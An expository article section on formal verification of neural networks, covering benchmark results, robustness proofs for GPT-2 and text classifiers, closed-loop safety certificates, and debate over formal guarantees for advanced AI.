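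Queries on ReLU networks are NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that queries on networks with smooth activation functions are at least as hard, but that their exact complexity is still an open question. The exponentials in softmax also raise the decidability problem that Bollig describes for such networks.

The competition's simplified vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and each colour value can change by only one step out of 255. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 queries undecided.

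The competition's text benchmark avoids the problem by leaving the transformer out of the verification. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs.

Researchers who check whole language models mostly use sound but incomplete methods. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, which represents the possible values at each layer as a *zonotope*, a centre plus bounded multiples of several direction vectors. CORA carries a zonotope through a weighted sum exactly, and approximates a curved function with a straight line plus an interval that covers the error. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also uses zonotopes to seek formal guarantees of fairness and robustness for language models. NeuralSAT's developers are working on ZonoGPT, a set representation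 for large GPT models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the full GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks. The constraint is that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. Calculating precisely how each of GPT-2's 50,257 token scores depends on the input would take too much computation, so the method does this only for the highest-scoring tokens and uses a cruder bound for the rest.

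The tests used 50 samples for each size of change. In one setting, 25 samples passed the precise comparison with the leading tokens but failed the cruder bound on the rest of the vocabulary, so the constraint remained undecided for those samples. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* describes tightening that bound as the most immediate way to handle larger changes.

Even a successful proof of this kind is far from a safety guarantee for a chatbot. It covers only the next token after one prompt, whereas a reply can contain hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it. The region contains small numerical changes to the prompt, which may not correspond to any other text a user could type.

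Size is another obstacle. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2. In 32-bit format, its weights alone would take up 700 GB, enough to fill about 30 of the competition's largest GPUs, and the verifier would need more memory to store bounds. More GPUs could solve the storage problem, but they wouldn't make the bounds tighter.

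## Does the constraint capture what people mean by safe?

A solver can prove only the constraint it receives. How closely that constraint can match what people mean by "safe" depends mostly on what the network's inputs stand for.

### Inputs that people can read

Small controllers suit the method well. The aircraft networks have five inputs, each a distance, an angle or a speed. Every point in an input region describes an encounter that an engineer can picture, and the forbidden action is one of five named advisories. The network receives rescaled numbers, but the rescaling is reversible, so engineers can convert a counterexample back into feet and degrees. The constraint can still be wrong, as with the slow, distant intruder, but engineers can notice the error by reading the counterexample.

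A yes/no input is harder to constrain. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives the example of an input where 0 means yes and 1 means no. The query could require "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such "or" slows the search, so most users write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. That range includes values such as 0.97, which is neither yes nor no. An unsatisfiable answer still covers both 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 is a false alarm. The aircraft networks avoid this problem for the previous advisory because each of its five values has its own networks.

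This mismatch between the things people reason about and the numbers a network receives is called the *embedding gap*. It is wider for images. A robustness box lets each pixel change by a few steps out of 255, so it includes the original picture with any pattern of faint noise but leaves out most of the changes people care about. If a sharp black-and-white edge moves one pixel to the side, the pixels along it change by 255 steps. A robustness proof for a photo of a road sign therefore doesn't cover the same sign photographed a moment later.

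Describing the region in physical terms can narrow the gap. In a competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator network takes a distance and some random noise and produces a camera image of a vehicle, which a second network processes. The combined network has only five inputs, so a region can cover a range of distances instead of a range of pixel values. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce from those inputs, but those images may differ from what a real camera records.

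### Sentences as boxes

Text poses a further problem because most points between two sentences are not sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *NLP Verification* with two classifiers. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may need to avoid answering. Their method is the basis of safeNLP, the text benchmark in VNN-COMP.

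The classifier receives each sentence as a vector of 30 numbers. For each sentence, the researchers generate variations with typos, missing words or different phrasing, and convert those into vectors. They rotate the data so that a box fits more tightly, then draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The solver checks whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

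In the two-dimensional running example, suppose "far apart" (y > 0.5) means "this is a question about being a robot", and three versions of one question land at (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0.35). The outputs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65, so the network classifies all three correctly. The box around them runs from 0.8 to 1 and from 0.1 to 0.35. At its corner (0.8, 0.35) the output is 0.45, so the query is satisfiable, although none of the three versions lands there. A fourth version might land at (0.75, 0.05). The network classifies that point correctly too, but no proof about the box would cover it because it lies outside.

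A triangle around the three points would leave out the bad corner, and the constraint would hold throughout the triangle. But in 30 dimensions, the number of steps needed to find the tightest such shape around p points grows like p¹⁵, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ for 17 points.

Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured both effects with ERAN, an incomplete verifier. In the table, "proved" is the share of boxes for which the proof succeeded, and "covered" is the share of newly generated variations that fell inside any box, proved or not.

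| Boxes | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: covered | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each number may change by 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Each number may change by 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Drawn around variations | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The first row has high proof rates, but its boxes around the medical questions contained just 10 of 11,209 new variations. Boxes drawn around variations did better than fixed-size boxes of similar or smaller volume. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of these boxes for robot questions and 61.57% for medical ones, more than ERAN did. Training the classifiers on the worst points in such boxes raised these figures to 45.12% and 82.24%.

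In a later test, the proved boxes contained 70.6% of the medical variations and 21.65% of the robot ones. These figures probably overstate the share of unseen sentences that the proofs cover, because the test seems to have reused the sentences generated for drawing the boxes. The test had 15,530 and 44,013 variations, which exactly match the numbers generated for that purpose.

The boxes can also contain sentences that don't belong there. One proved box of questions about being a robot contained "You a chump", a variation of "Are you a chump?". The proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat this sentence as a question about being a robot. Such errors were rare, affecting at most 3 of 3,400 boxes for robot questions and none for medical ones.

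One problem is that the variations may change the meaning. Some were written by a language model, which in one case turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" Two people checked a sample of the model's variations and judged that between 70% and 88% kept the right label, depending on the person and the dataset.

The gap affects counterexamples as well as proofs. Most of the safeNLP queries in the 2026 competition ended in a violation. Each violation is a list of 30 numbers that the classifier misclassifies. But no one can convert those numbers back into a sentence, so it's unclear whether any question a user could type would produce them.

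Casadio and colleagues suggest placing a verified classifier in front of a chatbot as a filter. If a question's vector falls in a proved box, the classifier is certain to flag it, and the system can give a fixed reply instead of passing the question to the chatbot. If the vector of a question that shouldn't be flagged falls in a box, the worst result is an unnecessary refusal. The guarantee doesn't cover questions whose vectors fall outside the boxes. It also depends on a 22-million-parameter language model that computes the vectors and is not part of the proof.

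### One decision or many?

Even a perfect constraint on a network's output covers only one decision at a time. In the running example, suppose a trolley runs on a track from 0 to 1, with a marker at 0.5. The network receives the trolley's position as x1 and the marker's position as x2, and the trolley then moves left by y. The constraint "no move is longer than 0.5" holds everywhere on the track. But a trolley at 0.4 moves to 0.3, then to 0.1, and then to −0.3, which is off the end of the track, even though each move is within the limit.

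The aircraft constraints have the same weakness. One of them forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated rapidly between left and right turns would satisfy this constraint while the aircraft kept flying almost straight ahead.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) divides a proof about a whole system into three steps. In the first, the solver proves that the network satisfies a constraint. The second shows that the constraint still holds when the network's numbers are converted into physical quantities. The third shows that any controller with this property keeps the system safe.

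Her example is a self-driving car that follows another car moving at constant speed. If the rear car brakes with deceleration B, a closing speed of v falls to zero over v²/(2B). At 10 metres per second with B = 5, this distance is 10 metres, so if the gap is 12 metres, the cars end up 2 metres apart. The constraint requires the network to brake with at least B whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B). Together with the equations of motion, this rules out a collision.

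As written, the constraint also requires the car to brake hard even when it is a kilometre behind, so a car that obeyed it would be safe but useless. A practical version would require hard braking only when the gap is close to the limit. Both versions contain v², which linear arithmetic can't express. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of 50 queries on adaptive cruise control with non-linear constraints.

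The proof also depends on the front car keeping a constant speed. If both cars brake equally hard, the closing speed stays at 10 metres per second and the 12-metre gap disappears in 1.2 seconds. The network still satisfies its constraint, and the proof is still correct for a front car at constant speed.

### Checking the whole loop

*Closed-loop* verification includes the system that the network controls. The user supplies a model of how the system's state changes, and the tool calculates which states the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on. Suppose the trolley starts between 0.4 and 0.45. It is between 0.3 and 0.4 after one step, between 0.1 and 0.3 after two, and between −0.3 and 0.1 after three, so it may have left the track. CORA and NNV can both do this analysis, and ARCH-COMP, a separate yearly competition, has a category for it.

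Such a calculation covers only a limited number of steps. A *safety certificate* of the kind that Clement and colleagues trained covers any number of steps, because it marks only safe states whose next state is also marked. For the trolley, we can mark the positions from 0.5 to 1. They are all on the track, and from any of them the trolley moves to 0.5, which is also marked. A trolley that starts at a marked position therefore never leaves the track.

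Two ordinary queries can check this certificate. One searches for a marked position off the track, and the other for a marked position whose next position isn't marked. Both are unsatisfiable here. If we marked everything from 0.4 to 1, the second query would return a violation such as 0.4, because the next position is 0.3. A certificate that marks nothing passes both checks vacuously, so the number of marked states also matters.

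VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark contains queries of this kind. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the input region is the system's entire state space, and each network file combines the certificate with the controller, the safety limits and the equations of motion. An ordinary verifier can therefore treat the whole system as a single network. The 2026 version has 12 such networks, with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. They are all ReLU networks, so they can only approximate equations of motion that aren't piecewise linear.

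Larger certificates take a lot of computation to check. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) calls this arguably the main drawback of learning them. It replaces the exact conditions with stricter linear ones that are quicker to verify but may reject a valid certificate.

For a system that moves continuously, the certificate can be a boundary that the system never crosses. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a point starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin, with the starting points inside it and the forbidden disc outside. SMT solvers proved both of these facts and that the controls stay within their limits. The last condition is that the point moves inwards whenever it is on the circle. The solver timed out on this condition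 after 30 seconds because the formula contains a cosine, but a proof in Lean established it.

All these results assume that the equations describe the real system. If wind pushes the point outwards and the equations don't include wind, the certificate doesn't guarantee safety. Engineers can add a range of possible wind forces to the model, but they have to think of wind first and choose a wide enough range.

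### Formal guarantees for advanced AI

The car-following proof combines equations for how the cars move, a definition of a collision, and a method of proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes the same structure for advanced AI. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, is a co-author.

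Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model. He added that the measurements needed for such a model are often unavailable. The car example needs two equations and two measurements, but a comparable model of a chatbot answering a user's request for laboratory advice would have to cover the chemistry, the biology and what the user does next.

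Some harms are also hard to define. A collision means the gap is zero, but manipulation and bad advice have no similar test. Casadio and colleagues had trouble even with the much simpler category of "questions about being a robot". Their two annotators agreed poorly on which variations kept the right label, and the researchers ask whether "what is your favorite food" should prompt a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine.

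Scale is the third objection, since it is already difficult to prove that GPT-2's next token won't change.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, replied to such criticisms in 2025. She stressed that the guarantees are always relative to a world model and are not guarantees of absolute safety. They can, for instance, limit the probability of harm. She accepted that the proposal depends on getting better at building formal models at a much larger scale, and argued that AI could help.

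Another way to deal with scale is to verify a large model's output instead of the model itself. Cao and colleagues built a system that does this for control problems. The language model's size doesn't matter, because nobody has to trust the model or analyse its weights.

This is good evidence that the verifier part of the proposal can work, but it doesn't address the other two parts, the world model and the specification. Each of the 105 test problems came with its equations of motion and, where safety was the goal, a definition of the unsafe states. Only 25 had five or more state variables. Engineers may be able to write an adequate world model and specification for a factory robot or a power grid, but the first two objections still stand for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people.

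### Proofs about code

Language models can also write proofs about ordinary software, and this work has advanced quickly. Human experts produced the early successes, such as CompCert, a 2005 C compiler with a proof of correctness. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the project. Philipp's AI-written proof checkers are another example. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues that AI-written code should routinely come with such proofs. Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that the expense still keeps verified code rare in production.

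These proofs are about programs that a model writes, not the model's weights. A programmer can state exactly what a sorting function should do for every possible list, and the proof can follow the function's steps. A network's weights have no steps with a known meaning, so a verifier has to work through bounds and cases instead. A proof that the sorting function is correct also doesn't apply to the model that wrote it, which could still give dangerous advice in its next conversation.

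A program that contains a network, as in the car example, needs both kinds of proof. Komendantskaya describes a language called Vehicle, in which the user writes one specification for both. Vehicle sends the constraint on the network to Marabou and passes the result to Agda, a language for writing programs and proofs, where the user can prove that the rest of the system is safe. The braking argument also needs differential equations, which other proof tools handle better than Agda, but in 2025 Vehicle could not yet connect to those tools.
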